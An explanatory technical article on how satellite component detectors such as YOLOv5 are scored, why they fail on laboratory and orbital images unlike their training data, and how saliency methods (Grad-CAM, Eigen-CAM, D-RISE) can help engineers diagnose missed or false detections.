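# What explanation methods reveal about satellite detectors tested on unfamiliar images

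## Satellite component detectors and why their errors need explaining

A satellite component detector is a neural network that draws a labelled box around each solar panel, body, antenna or thruster in a camera image of a satellite. Engineers are developing these detectors for on-orbit servicing, in which one spacecraft repairs or refuels another, and for active debris removal, in which a spacecraft captures a dead satellite and takes it out of orbit. The approaching spacecraft is called the chaser, and the satellite it approaches is the target. The US Space Surveillance Network tracks more than 27,000 pieces of debris larger than 10 centimetres. About a third of them are decommissioned spacecraft, according to *SpaceYOLO* (Mahendrakar, White and colleagues, 2023), one of several Florida Institute of Technology studies that this field draws on.

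Most dockings so far have been with targets that made docking easier. Autonomous missions from Japan's ETS-VII in 1997 to the American Orbital Express in 2007 serviced satellites that carried navigation aids and capture fittings and held a steady attitude (Mahendrakar, White et al., 2023, *Performance Study of YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN for Autonomous Navigation*). In 2020 Northrop Grumman's MEV-1 docked with a satellite that had no such aids, but MEV-1 could use the satellite's apogee kick motor and launch adapter ring, which are common on spacecraft in geostationary orbit. A derelict of unknown design may have neither, and it may also be tumbling or broken. Most servicing approaches still assume a cooperative target with known geometry, according to *Markerless Multi-Modal Autonomous Robotic Inspection of Large Space Structures* (2026).

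Without a model of the target, the chaser has to use its cameras to work out where it can take hold and what it must avoid. Flat body panels and conical engine nozzles are candidates for docking, while thin solar panels and antennas break easily and can obstruct the approach. Mahendrakar, White and Tiwari (2024), in *SpY*, argue that locating the spacecraft as a whole or estimating its orientation doesn't give enough detail, because the chaser could still hit a fragile part. A component detector locates the individual parts, so guidance software can plan a path around the hazards.

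The detector has to run on the chaser because sending images to the ground and commands back takes too long for real-time analysis (Meni, Mahendrakar and colleagues, 2024, *Taking a PEEK into YOLOv5 for Satellite Component Recognition*). But on-board computers are weak. For inspector spacecraft, *A New Dataset and Performance Benchmark for Real-time Spacecraft Segmentation* (2025) assumes a four-core processor, less than 4 gigabytes of memory and less than 0.95 seconds per image. On small computers of roughly this class, the *SpaceYOLO* study reports 2 to 5 images per second for the detector YOLOv5 and about 0.2 for Faster R-CNN, a slower and generally more accurate design. A target turning at 5 degrees per second, a rate the Florida group has used in its laboratory, rotates 25 degrees between two Faster R-CNN images and at most 2.5 degrees between two YOLOv5 images. The group chose YOLOv5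 mainly for its speed. Training needs far more computing power and takes place on the ground, so any faults in the trained network are still present in flight.

### From an image to a list of boxes

YOLOv5 ("You Only Look Once", version 5) is a single-stage detector, meaning that one network maps the pixels of an image directly to boxes and labels. Its input is a colour image, often resized to 640 by 640 pixels, with three numbers for each pixel. The network processes the image with convolutional filters, which are small grids of weights. Each filter slides across the image, multiplies the values beneath it by its weights and adds up the results, producing a grid of sums called a feature map. Training adjusts the weights to make the final boxes and labels more accurate. Meni and colleagues examined two filters in the first layer of their satellite detector and found that one had become sensitive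 to horizontal edges and the other to vertical ones, so each brought out different lines on a solar panel.

The network has 25 modules, numbered 0 to 24, in three parts. The backbone (modules 0 to 9) extracts features from progressively larger areas of the image as the feature maps shrink. The neck (modules 10 to 23) combines fine detail from the early maps with the broader patterns in the later ones. The head (module 24) turns the combined maps into predicted boxes and class scores.

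The network makes predictions at three scales so that it can find both a small thruster and a large panel. Each scale has its own grid, and Ultralytics, which develops YOLOv5, gives the grid spacings as 8, 16 and 32 pixels. A 640-pixel image therefore has grids of 80 by 80, 40 by 40 and 20 by 20 cells, suited to small, medium and large objects. Each cell starts with three template boxes of different shapes, called anchors, which the head adjusts to fit any object there. Together, the 8,400 cells produce 25,200 candidate boxes per image, nearly all of which contain nothing of interest.

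With four component classes, each candidate consists of nine numbers. Four give the centre, width and height of the box. One is the objectness score, which estimates how likely the box is to contain any object, and four score the classes: antenna, body, solar panel and thruster. YOLOv5 multiplies objectness by the class score to get the confidence of a detection, and it discards candidates below a chosen threshold. Because confidence depends on the network's training, it may not match how often detections are correct, especially on images unlike the training set.

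Several surviving candidates usually cover the same object. A step called non-maximum suppression removes the duplicates by keeping the most confident box, deleting others that overlap it heavily, and repeating this with the next most confident remaining box. The result is a short list of objects, such as two solar panels, a body and an antenna, each with a box and a confidence.

### Scoring the boxes

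To score a detector, people draw the correct boxes by hand and compare the predicted boxes with them. The usual measure of agreement is intersection over union (IoU), the area the two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. Suppose the correct box is 100 by 100 pixels and the predicted box is the same size but 20 pixels too far to the right. The boxes share 80 × 100 = 8,000 pixels and together cover 10,000 + 10,000 − 8,000 = 12,000 pixels, so the IoU is 8,000 / 12,000, or about 0.67. That passes the common threshold of 0.5, as would any sideways shift of less than a third of the box's width. Smaller parts therefore allow smaller shifts, and a thruster 20 pixels across would fail with a shift of only 7 pixels.

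A detection is a true positive when its class is right and its IoU with a hand-drawn box of that class exceeds the threshold. Each object can have only one, so a second good box on the same panel counts as a false positive, along with every other wrong box. An object without a true positive is a false negative. Two ratios follow:

- Precision = true positives / (true positives + false positives), the share of the detector's boxes that are correct.
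- Recall = true positives / (true positives + false negatives), the share of the objects present that the detector finds and labels correctly.

If a set of images contains 10 antennas and the detector draws 8 antenna boxes, 6 of them correct, its precision for antennas is 0.75 and its recall is 0.60. Lowering the confidence threshold keeps more boxes, which tends to raise recall and reduce precision. Mean average precision (mAP) summarizes this trade-off across all thresholds. For each class, the calculation ranks all detections in the test set by confidence, computes precision and recall after each one, and measures the area under the resulting precision-recall curve. The mAP is the mean of these areas over all classes and ranges from 0 to 1. "mAP@0.5" means that the IoU threshold was 0.5.

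For close approaches, Mahendrakar and colleagues give most weight to recall because they consider failing to detect a hazard correctly the most harmful error. A single recall figure for all components can still be misleading. In their laboratory images, the standard YOLOv5 detector found 55.5% of the bodies but only 1.0% of the thrusters.

### Four kinds of error

Precision and recall reflect how many errors a detector makes but give little information about the kinds of error. *TIDE* (Bolya, Foley and colleagues, 2020), a toolbox for analysing detectors, uses class and IoU to sort errors into categories, four of which matter most here.

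| Error | How to recognise it | Example | Effect on the count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed object | No detection accounts for the object, even one with the wrong class or a poor fit | An antenna with no box | One false negative |
| False detection | The box has an IoU of 0.1 or less with every object | A "solar panel" on empty background | One false positive |
| Wrong class | The IoU is at least 0.5, but with an object of another class | A solar panel labelled "body" | A false positive for bodies, usually a false negative for panels |
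| Badly placed box | The class is right, but the IoU lies between 0.1 and 0.5 | A box around one end of a long panel | A false positive, usually also a false negative |

The toolbox has two further categories, for duplicate boxes and for boxes that are both misplaced and mislabelled.

These errors could affect a mission in different ways. A missed antenna leaves a hazard off the map. Labelling a panel as body is arguably worse, since it presents a fragile surface as a place to dock. A badly placed box may do little harm, because marking part of a panel as a hazard is still better than marking none of it. For example, the *SpY* detector sometimes drew small boxes within a long panel and correctly labelled them as solar panels, but each one counted as false because it covered too little of the panel.

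Some errors also leave less evidence than others. In *From internal representations to model improvement through prediction errors*, Nakaya, Higuchi and Ishida (2026) used the same kind of error categories with YOLOv8, a later detector in the family. They used the network's internal features and outputs to estimate which predicted boxes were wrong and in what way. Adding the internal features improved the identification of errors in 15 of 16 test conditions, though for wrong classes alone it helped in only two. The method starts from predicted boxes, and a missed object has none. Any explanation that starts from a detection has the same difficulty with missed objects, the errors that worry mission designers most.

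### What an accuracy score leaves out

Two detectors can earn nearly the same score while making different mixes of errors. Bolya and colleagues measured the effect of each type of error by correcting one type at a time and recording how much the score rose. In one comparison, changing how a network ranked its outputs raised the score only from 58.1 to 58.3 out of 100. The loss from badly placed outputs fell by 1.5 points, but the losses from wrong classes and false detections grew.

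A detector's score can also hold up while it misses many more objects. *ContextShift* (Zlotnikov, Lazarovich and Ben-Shahar, 2026) replaced the backgrounds in photographs of everyday objects without changing how the objects looked. Across a range of natural backgrounds, a recent YOLO model kept 93% of its average precision but missed 159% more objects. This is possible if misses were rare to begin with. For example, they might have risen from 5 in 100 objects to 13 in 100, an increase that would matter if the objects were antennas. The experiment involved no satellites, but because only the background changed, it isolates a weakness that matters for satellite detectors.

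A background that influences a detector is an example of a spurious cue, a feature that affects the detector but is not part of the object being detected. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) cites the standard medical example, a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. Such a cue can raise the test score as long as the test images share it with the training images, but it can cause errors when they do not.

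An out-of-distribution image differs systematically from the detector's training images, for example in lighting, background or satellite design. Satellite detectors are likely to meet such images because labelled close-range photographs of real spacecraft are scarce. The Florida group therefore trained its detector on 1,231 images from the web, many of them renderings from mission-planning software and from the game *Kerbal Space Program*. *Domain Adaptive Object Detection for Space Applications with Real-Time Constraints* (2025) lists lighting, background, surface texture and camera noise among the differences between simulated and real orbital images. A target of unknown design adds another difference. The Florida group's detector fell from an mAP@0.5 of 0.587 on held-out web images to 0.377 on a laboratory mock-up.

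Detectors' scores on familiar images are a poor guide to which detector will work well on unfamiliar ones. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in the random seed, the number that sets the random choices made in training. On ordinary test images, their accuracy averaged 75.9% and varied by about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same images, it averaged 19.7% and varied by 2.4 points, and a network's rank on the ordinary images was a poor predictor of its rank on the pixelated ones. Classifiers label a whole image and draw no boxes, but a detector's training leaves room for the same kind of variation. A good result on unfamiliar images can also come about by accident, as *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) warns, and the network may still fail unexpectedly elsewhere.

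A blind spot is a kind of object or condition that the detector systematically misses, such as thrusters, or panels lit from one side. The misses continue for as long as the condition behind them lasts, so a detector running at five frames per second makes five of them every second. The *SpaceYOLO* study defends the fast, less accurate detector by arguing that later frames will soon correct an occasional miss, which is reasonable for misses that come and go between frames but not for blind spots.

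Suppose two detectors have the same recall in a laboratory test, each missing a quarter of the solar panels. One misses a panel whenever a door frame stands behind it, and the other whenever hard sidelight leaves half the panel black. The first fault is a laboratory artefact, an error caused by something in the test room that would not be present in orbit. Covering the door frame would remove it from the test, though other clutter in orbit, such as the edge of the Earth, might have a similar effect. The second fault would also affect the chaser in space, where hard sidelight is common.

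Meni and colleagues tried to make this distinction for a real detector with PEEK, a method that computes saliency maps from the network's feature maps. A saliency map is a heat map over the image that marks the regions an explanation method associates with the network's processing or output. If the map is bright over the door frame, an engineer has a reason to cover the frame and rerun the test, which the recall figure alone would not have provided.

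## Testing the detector on images unlike its training data

The Florida group tested its detector first on web images kept out of training, then on photographs of a satellite model in a darkened laboratory. The laboratory images changed the satellite, lighting, background and camera all at once, as a real mission would. The drop in accuracy between the two tests therefore gives a rough idea of how well the detector handles unfamiliar images, but it doesn't show which change caused the drop.

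### The web images

The group's training set, the Web Satellite Dataset, combines the images from mission-planning software and *Kerbal Space Program* with renderings of NASA's spacecraft models and some pictures of real spacecraft. Mahendrakar and colleagues excluded duplicates and accepted an image only if a person could tell the components apart and their shapes were true to real hardware. These rules make the labels reliable. They probably also favour clear, well-lit views over the hard shadows common in orbit, since a person could not recognise a panel lost in shadow.

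Meni and colleagues randomly split the 1,231 images into 60% for training (about 740), 20% for choosing settings (the validation images) and 20% for the final test (about 246). The detector scored an mAP@0.5 of 0.587 on the test images. Mahendrakar and colleagues later described the split as 80/20 and called 0.587 a validation score. If they are right, the score is slightly inflated, because engineers choose settings that do well on the validation images. Under either description, the held-out images come from the same sources as the training images, and a random split can put one view of a spacecraft in the training set and another in the held-out set. The score therefore measures performance in familiar conditions, and even there the detector made many mistakes.

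To make the detector more tolerant of variation, the group also trained it on altered copies of the images, a technique called augmentation. They rotated the images, covered parts with black boxes, added random noise and turned some grey. Rotation helps with a tumbling target, and noise imitates a poor camera sensor. But the laboratory test also moved the light source, changed the scene behind the satellite and gave a solar panel a new outline, and none of the alterations reproduced those changes.

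### The laboratory test

The ORION test room at Florida Tech has a workspace of 5.5 by 3.5 metres. Black paint and curtains cover its walls, floor, ceiling and windows to limit stray light on the target. A 350-watt daylight-coloured LED panel simulates the sun. One motorised mount turns the satellite mock-up, and another carries the camera of the simulated chaser. The mock-up, which did not appear in the detector's training images, has solar panels, an antenna, a thruster and a body wrapped in material that resembles the insulating foil on real spacecraft. Engineers call photographs from this kind of set-up hardware-in-the-loop (HIL) images, because a physical target and camera replace part of the simulation.

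For the first test, Meni and colleagues filmed the mock-up under extreme lighting as it turned at 1.5 degrees per second for three minutes, or three-quarters of a full turn. They labelled 1,800 frames from two videos. The detector's mAP@0.5 on these frames was 0.377, 36% below its score on the web images. Meni and colleagues considered this relatively good by the standards of object-detection research.

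The 1,800 frames provide far less evidence than 1,800 photographs of different satellites would, because neighbouring frames were almost identical. At 30 frames per second, the mock-up turned only a twentieth of a degree from one frame to the next.

Laboratory results also influenced the choice of network. Meni and colleagues compared five small detectors from versions 5 to 8 of the YOLO family. YOLOv5s and YOLOv8s were the most accurate on held-out synthetic images, but YOLOv5s did significantly better on the mock-up. An engineer with only the synthetic scores could have chosen the worse network for an unfamiliar satellite. If each score came from a single training run, some of the gap may be luck, since D'Amour and colleagues found that the random seed alone can shift accuracy on unfamiliar images. Because the laboratory score helped determine the choice of network, it is also a slightly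 optimistic estimate of accuracy on the next satellite.

### Which components the detector missed

In a later test under more conditions, Mahendrakar and colleagues fitted the mock-up with three solar panel designs in turn (longitudinal, horizontal and ten-sided) and filmed each version under four lighting settings, producing 12 sets of images. The mock-up turned at 5 degrees per second, 3.5 metres from the camera, and the group kept one frame per second, so successive frames showed noticeably different views. The plain YOLOv5 detector scored an mAP@0.5 of 0.361, close to the earlier 0.377, but its recall varied greatly between components.

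| Component | Recall |
|---|---|
| Body | 0.555 |
| Solar panels, all designs | 0.363 |
| Longitudinal panels | 0.585 |
| Horizontal panels | 0.313 |
| Ten-sided panels | 0.191 |
| Antenna | 0.157 |
| Thruster | 0.010 |

The detector did worst on thrusters. With a recall of 0.010, it would find about three of the 320 that the group labelled in its laboratory images. It also missed roughly five in six antennas, a serious weakness in a system that is supposed to keep the chaser away from them.

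Wrong labels were common among the errors. Mahendrakar and colleagues counted 942 across the test, 694 of them outside the body class. Poorly placed boxes may explain some of the failures on small parts, where even a slight shift can cause a detection to fail.

The recall figures depend on the confidence threshold. The mean of the four component recalls is 0.271, below the mAP of 0.361. Average precision for a class can't exceed the highest recall the detector reaches at any threshold, so the difference suggests that the detector also drew correct boxes with confidence below the threshold. An engineer investigating an antenna the detector missed could look among these discarded boxes, since an explanation method could start from one of them.

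Other evidence suggests that small parts are hard to detect for reasons beyond this detector and this mock-up. In *Post-Launch Capability Expansion of Vision–Language Models via Prompting for On-Orbit Spacecraft Inspection*, Welsh, Putane and colleagues (2026) tested SAM3, a general-purpose model that outlines whatever a text prompt describes. They gave it no training on spacecraft components and tested it on 129 images from an enlarged version of the Web Satellite Dataset. SAM3's average precision at an IoU threshold of 0.5 was 0.639 for bodies, 0.598 for solar panels, 0.221 for antennas and 0.081 for thrusters. The parts ranked in the same order in the Florida laboratory.

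These figures measure average precision for outlines, so they aren't directly comparable with recall for boxes. Still, two very different models had trouble with the same parts on different satellites. According to Welsh and colleagues, small parts are difficult because they occupy few pixels and have low contrast, and thrusters also look different from different viewpoints. Describing the body's boxy or cylindrical shape in the prompt, instead of just naming the body, raised average precision for bodies from 0.267 to 0.485 on the images the researchers used to develop the prompts.

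Size is a less obvious explanation for the results on solar panels. Recall with longitudinal panels was three times as high as with ten-sided ones, although the rest of the mock-up stayed the same. The average of 0.363 hides this difference, and a team that tested only the longitudinal panels would have greatly overestimated the detector. One possible reason for the difference is that the web images contain few many-sided panels, which the group could check by counting them. The weakness could matter in orbit, where the Cygnus cargo ship, for example, has two nearly round panels.

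The averages also don't show how the misses are distributed over a turn. With a recall of 0.313, the detector could be missing the horizontal panel more or less at random in about two frames out of three, or it could be finding the panel reliably during a third of each turn and never during the rest. In the second case, the detector would have a blind spot. At 5 degrees per second, a blind arc of 90 degrees lasts 18 seconds. Sorting the misses by the mock-up's orientation and by lighting setting would distinguish the two cases without a saliency map.

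### Changing one thing at a time

The web images differ from the laboratory photographs in at least five ways: the satellite's design, the lighting, the background, the camera and whether the image is a rendering. An engineer can find out how much each difference matters by changing only that one and measuring recall again for every component.

| Difference | What to change | What to hold fixed |
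|---|---|---|
| Satellite design | Swap one part for another of the same class | Room, lamp, camera and orientation |
| Lighting | Move or dim the lamp | Mock-up, orientation, background and camera settings |
| Background | Replace the pixels behind the satellite | Every pixel of the satellite itself |
| Camera | Photograph the same scene with a second camera | The scene and the viewpoint |
| Rendering | Render a 3D model of the mock-up to match a photograph | Design, orientation, lighting and background |

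Swapping the solar panels comes close to this ideal for design. For lighting, only one pair of the four settings differs in a single respect. In both, the lamp ran at 5% power at a height of 40 inches, and the angle of the light changed from 0 to 45 degrees. But the recall figures are averaged over all four settings, so they don't show the effect of changing the angle.

In *SATSPLATYOLO*, Nguyen, Sandidge and colleagues (2024) compared two versions of YOLOv5, one trained on photographs of the mock-up and one trained without any images of it. They tested both on other photographs of the mock-up, taken in front of a green screen with the lamp at full power. Before testing, they replaced the green pixels with black to remove the room from the picture.

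| | Mock-up in training | Mock-up not in training |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.770 | 0.544 |
| Recall | 0.728 | 0.384 |
| mAP@0.5 | 0.758 | 0.432 |

Both versions were tested on the same images, so image difficulty can't explain the gap. The comparison between 0.587 and 0.377 is weaker in this respect because those figures come from separate test sets, and the laboratory images might have been harder than the web images even for a detector well trained on the mock-up.

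The gap still has more than one possible cause. The extra training photographs showed the detector both the shape of the mock-up and how shiny foil looks through a real camera. Training a third version on photographs of a different mock-up in the same room would help to separate these effects. If it scored close to 0.758, the main benefit would have come from training on real photographs taken in those conditions. A score close to 0.432 would mean that the detector needed training on the particular satellite.

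The lamp, the distance and the views changed along with the background, so the difference between 0.432 in this test and 0.377 in the first laboratory test can't be attributed to the black background alone. Nguyen and colleagues found that YOLOv5 made almost no mistakes in detecting the body, whether or not it had trained on the mock-up. In the 12-set test, however, its recall for bodies was only 0.555. If the mock-up had the same body in both tests, an unfamiliar design can't be the main reason for the missed bodies. Dimmer light, the greater distance and objects in the room are possible reasons.

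Some faults appear only when two conditions occur together. A panel half in shadow may be easy to find against the bright Earth but almost invisible against black space. An engineer who varied the background only in full light, and the lighting only in front of the Earth, would miss the problem. Any combination that engineers have reason to suspect needs its own test.

Even a complete set of these tests couldn't show how a satellite's design affects detection if they all used one mock-up. The Florida group changed the solar panels but kept the same body, antenna and thruster, so the antenna recall of 0.157 describes one antenna design on one satellite. More photographs of that antenna would make the figure more precise, but showing how the detector handles antennas in general would take a range of antennas, preferably on several different bodies.

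Larger image collections can supply some of the missing variety. *A New Dataset and Performance Benchmark for Real-time Spacecraft Segmentation* provides nearly 64,000 images of spacecraft models on real and synthetic backgrounds, including city lights and auroras, with added camera noise and distortion. Testers could use the same method to put one satellite on many backgrounds or many satellites on the same background. The benchmark task is to separate a spacecraft from its background, so a test of component detectors would also need labels for the individual parts. In composite images, the light on the spacecraft may not match the scene behind it.

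### Whether laboratory images can stand in for orbital ones

A laboratory can produce thousands of photographs of a mock-up satellite under controlled light, with real reflections and camera noise that renderings only approximate. But Park and D'Amico (2024) point out in *Bridging the Domain Gap for Flight-Ready Spaceborne Vision* that an inexpensive mock-up has different materials and surfaces from the spacecraft it represents. The wear that cameras and satellites suffer in space is also hard to model before a mission.

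Park and D'Amico's work, which began at Stanford University, allows a direct comparison between laboratory and orbital images for a related task, estimating the position and orientation of a known satellite, Tango from the PRISMA mission. The Stanford dataset SPEED+ contains 59,960 synthetic images of Tango and 9,531 photographs of a mock-up, lit either softly by light boxes or harshly by a sunlamp. Park and D'Amico also had 25 labelled photographs of the real Tango in orbit. They trained 31 networks on synthetic images alone and measured the error in each network's orientation estimates.

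| Network | Synthetic images | Light boxes | Sunlamp | Orbit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B6 | 0.53° | 3.65° | 5.19° | 1.99° |
| ResMLP-S24 | 1.08° | 7.33° | 18.65° | 2.18° |
| HRFormer-S | 0.94° | 6.77° | 10.60° | 37.88° |

Every network had a mean error below 1.6 degrees on synthetic images. Under the sunlamp, mean errors ranged from about 5 to 26 degrees, so the networks differed much more in the laboratory than on synthetic images. For 26 of the 31 networks, the mean error was also larger under the sunlamp than in orbit.

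Laboratory results were a much less reliable guide to which network would do well in orbit. ResMLP-S24 was among the worst under the sunlamp but had an error of only about 2 degrees on the orbital photographs. HRFormer-S did better than ResMLP-S24 in both kinds of laboratory light but failed badly in orbit.

A change in training produced a similar mismatch between laboratory and orbital results. Park and D'Amico used style augmentation, which randomly alters the texture of the training images. The mean error fell from 6.49 to 6.16 degrees under the light boxes, from 13.18 to 9.80 degrees under the sunlamp, and from 36.45 to 2.40 degrees on the orbital photographs. An engineer with only the laboratory results would have seen a useful improvement but would not have known how much larger it was on the orbital photographs.

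Twenty-five photographs are too few for firm conclusions. A single estimate that is 180 degrees off adds 7.2 degrees to the mean, so five or six such failures could account for all of HRFormer-S's error. Park and D'Amico attach little statistical significance to the effect of augmentation in orbit. When they trained one network three times with different random seeds, its mean error had a standard deviation of 0.27 degrees under the light boxes and 3.96 degrees in orbit. The results are a reason to doubt that laboratory rankings carry over to orbit, but they can't show how often the rankings fail.

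The Florida detector has a harder task than these networks, which trained on tens of thousands of images of the same satellite they were later tested on. In these comparisons, Park and D'Amico also cropped each image around the satellite's true position, which removed much of the background. A component detector has to search the whole frame for parts of a satellite it may never have seen. The Stanford results therefore apply mainly to differences in lighting, surface materials and cameras. They support using a laboratory to look for faults, although the ResMLP-S24 result suggests that some of those faults may not appear in orbit. They offer much less support for treating an mAP of 0.377 as a forecast of performance in orbit. Engineers would need labelled orbital photographs of several satellites absent from the training images to make that forecast.

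## Choosing an explanation method for a detector

Saliency maps can suggest why a detector missed an antenna or drew a false box, but researchers developed most saliency methods for image classifiers, which are easier to explain than detectors.

A classifier gives the whole image one score per class, so the number to explain is obvious. To explain why YOLOv5 drew a solar panel box, an engineer has to pick one of its 25,200 candidates and then one of that candidate's nine numbers. The objectness score, the solar panel score and the width of the box may depend on different parts of the image. The explanation map also has to separate objects of the same class. If an image contains two solar panels and the map is bright over both, an engineer learns little about why the detector found the left one.

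Some methods hide part of the image and measure how the output changes. This is easy with a classifier, which still returns a score for each of the same classes. A detector may return a different number of boxes in slightly different places, so the method has to identify which new box corresponds to the original one. If the detector missed the object in the original image, there is no original box to match.

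A detection may also depend on cues outside its box. Petsiuk, Jain and colleagues (2021) found in *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps* that detectors used ski poles to find skis, and a tap to find the sink below it. A method limited to the inside of the box would miss such cues.

### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) introduced for classifiers, combines a network's feature maps according to how strongly each one affects a chosen score. It measures this effect using gradients, where the gradient at one cell of a feature map is the rate at which the score would change if that cell's value rose slightly.

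The method first runs the image through the network and stores the feature maps of one late layer. It then works backwards from the chosen score, y, to find the gradient at every cell of every map. Averaging the gradients over the Z cells of map k gives that map a single weight:

αₖ = (1/Z) × Σ ∂y/∂Aₖ(i, j), summed over all cells (i, j)

Here Aₖ(i, j) is the value of map k at row i and column j. The heat at each cell is the weighted sum of all the maps, with negative totals set to zero:

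L(i, j) = max(0, Σₖ αₖ Aₖ(i, j))

Selvaraju and colleagues discard the negative totals because they probably belong to other classes. The last step enlarges the grid of heat values to the size of the image. The calculation is fast because it takes one forward pass through the network and part of a backward pass, but it requires access to the feature maps and gradients.

For a detector, y can be the confidence of a single candidate box. The engineer has to take this value before non-maximum suppression, since gradients can't pass through a step that keeps or deletes boxes. The feature maps also have to come from the scale that produced the candidate.

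Grad-CAM weights each feature map by its average gradient. *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* (Draelos and Carin, 2020) showed that this averaging can make Grad-CAM highlight places a classifier did not use. Suppose a feature map has four cells with values 5, 0, 0 and 1, and the gradients there are 0, 0, 0 and 4. The average gradient is 1, so the map keeps its original values and the first cell is the brightest. Yet the gradient in that cell is zero, so a small change there would not affect the score.

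The problem is worse in detectors because each candidate comes from one cell of the final grid, and most of the gradients are zero. Petsiuk and colleagues found that Grad-CAM on YOLOv3, an earlier detector in the family, highlighted every object of a similar class instead of only the one they had selected. A Grad-CAM map for a satellite's left panel might therefore be as bright over the right panel.

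Hogan (2025), in *Explainable AI for Object Detection from Autonomous Vehicles*, adapted Grad-CAM to YOLOv5 and constrained it to individual bounding boxes, which gave separate maps for neighbouring vehicles. The same constraint helps to separate the explanations for two solar panels, but applying it by cropping the map also removes any heat over the background.

### Eigen-CAM

Eigen-CAM uses feature maps without gradients or class scores. Bany Muhammad and Yeasin (2020) designed it to find the strongest pattern in a layer's response to an image. The calculation starts by arranging the feature maps as a matrix O, with a row for each grid cell and a column for each filter. Singular value decomposition, a standard way of breaking a matrix into its main patterns, gives:

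O = UΣVᵀ

The first column of V, written v₁, is the first principal component. It is the combination of filters that accounts for the largest share of the layer's activity. Eigen-CAM measures how strongly each cell follows that combination:

L = Ov₁

For example, a layer might have two filters and three cells. The filters respond with 3 and 4 at a thruster, 6 and 8 at a door frame, and 0 and 0 at a patch of black curtain. These responses all follow one pattern, v₁ = (0.6, 0.8). The heat is 3 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.8 = 5 at the thruster, 10 at the door frame and 0 at the curtain.

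The door frame is brightest because the filters respond to it most strongly. The map would look the same even if later layers didn't use that response. It would also look the same whether the engineer wanted to explain a thruster, an antenna or a false detection, because the calculation uses neither the class nor the box. *CAManim* (2023) shows Eigen-CAM highlighting a dog when the target class was a cat in the same picture.

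Bany Muhammad and Yeasin consider this independence an advantage. When they altered photographs slightly to make a classifier give the wrong class, the Grad-CAM maps changed, but the Eigen-CAM maps stayed almost identical and still marked the object. Eigen-CAM is therefore useful for locating a misclassified object, but much less useful for explaining the error, because a map that stays the same when the predicted class changes can't show why the class changed.

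Crowded scenes are another weakness. *You Only Explain Once* (Kelly, Chockler and colleagues, 2023) applied a version of Eigen-CAM for YOLO to a shelf of wine bottles, and the heatmap was hot across almost the whole image. The paper also counted hot pixels outside the detected boxes as superfluous, on the assumption that a good explanation lies within the box. The ski poles and the tap are counterexamples, and the assumption is unsuitable for an engineer looking for background cues.

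Eigen-CAM can still give a hint about a missed object. If the map is bright over an antenna that the detector missed, the layer responded to something there, and a later stage may have lost it. PEEK also works from feature maps alone, so its maps should be read with similar caution.

### D-RISE

D-RISE uses only the detector's inputs and outputs. It repeatedly hides random parts of the image, runs the detector again and records how closely the new output matches the original detection. A region was probably important if the match tends to be close when the region is visible and poor when it is hidden.

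Petsiuk and colleagues make each mask from a coarse grid, usually 16 by 16, in which every cell has an even chance of being visible. They enlarge the grid smoothly to the size of the image and shift it by a random amount, so the cell edges fall in different places each time. Multiplying the image by the mask turns the hidden areas black.

The detector then produces a new set of candidates for each masked image, and D-RISE compares them with the target detection. The similarity between target t and candidate j is the product of three numbers:

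s(t, j) = IoU(t, j) × cos(Pₜ, Pⱼ) × Oⱼ

A candidate's similarity to the target detection is the product of three numbers: the overlap of the two boxes (IoU), the cosine similarity of their class scores, and the candidate's objectness. The cosine similarity is 1 when the class scores are in the same proportions and 0 when they have no class in common. A candidate with an IoU of 0.9, a class similarity of 0.99 and an objectness of 0.9 has a similarity of about 0.80. Because the numbers are multiplied, a box in the right place with the wrong class has a low similarity.

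The highest similarity among the candidates becomes the weight wᵢ of mask Mᵢ, and the saliency map is the weighted sum of the masks:

H = Σᵢ wᵢMᵢ

For example, suppose a detector has drawn a false solar panel box in a laboratory photograph that shows a table and a bare wall. Four masks give these results:

| Mask | Table | Wall | Similarity to the original detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Visible | Visible | 0.8 |
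| 2 | Visible | Hidden | 0.7 |
| 3 | Hidden | Visible | 0.1 |
| 4 | Hidden | Hidden | 0.2 |

The table is visible in the first two masks, so its heat is 0.8 + 0.7 = 1.5. The wall is visible in the first and third, so its heat is 0.8 + 0.1 = 0.9. Each is visible in two masks, so dividing by two gives averages of 0.75 for the table and 0.45 for the wall.

The wall's heat is well above zero even though the wall had no overall effect. The average similarity was 0.45 whether the wall was visible or hidden. The neutral value in this map is therefore 0.45, the average over all four masks. Regions with higher values support the detection, and regions with lower values work against it.

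Colours can obscure this distinction because software usually stretches the colour scale from the map's lowest value to its highest. *Enhancing Safety and Reliability of Object Detection in Aerial Imagery* (Ben Hassine, 2025), a project with the German Aerospace Center (DLR), found that dark blue usually marked regions that mattered little for confident detections, but for weak ones it could mark regions that lowered the confidence. Marking the neutral value on the colour scale would help readers tell the two apart.

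Four masks are enough to show the arithmetic, but a real image needs far more because each mask hides many things at once. Petsiuk and colleagues generally used 5,000. On a powerful graphics processor, this took about 70 seconds per image for YOLOv3 and 170 seconds for Faster R-CNN. Each run covers every detection in the image. At the YOLOv3 speed, the 1,800 frames of the first Florida laboratory test would take 35 hours. On a small flight computer that handles 2 to 5 images per second, a single frame would take 17 to 42 minutes.

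Mask resolution also limits how precisely the map can locate small satellite parts. In a 640-pixel image, each cell of a 16 by 16 mask is 40 pixels wide, twice the width of a 20-pixel thruster. A finer grid would separate the thruster from its surroundings better, but it needs more masks to give a clear map.

Black masks also work poorly on satellite images. Multiplying a black pixel by zero leaves it black, so masking empty space or a hard shadow changes nothing. D-RISE with black masks therefore could not reveal that a shadow across a panel caused a miss. Filling the masked areas with grey would make the shadow's effect measurable, though grey patches are unlike anything in orbit. But the Florida group trained its detector on images with black boxes over them, which may make it more tolerant of black masks than most detectors.

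D-RISE is especially useful because its target can be an object the detector missed. For a missed antenna, an engineer can supply a hand-drawn box, set the antenna score and objectness to 1, and look for masks that bring candidate detections closer to that target. Petsiuk and colleagues did this for a missed backpack, and the map highlighted its straps. They suggest that such a result means the network picked up useful features but lost the object at a later step. If the map highlights nothing relevant, the network may never have learned the necessary features.

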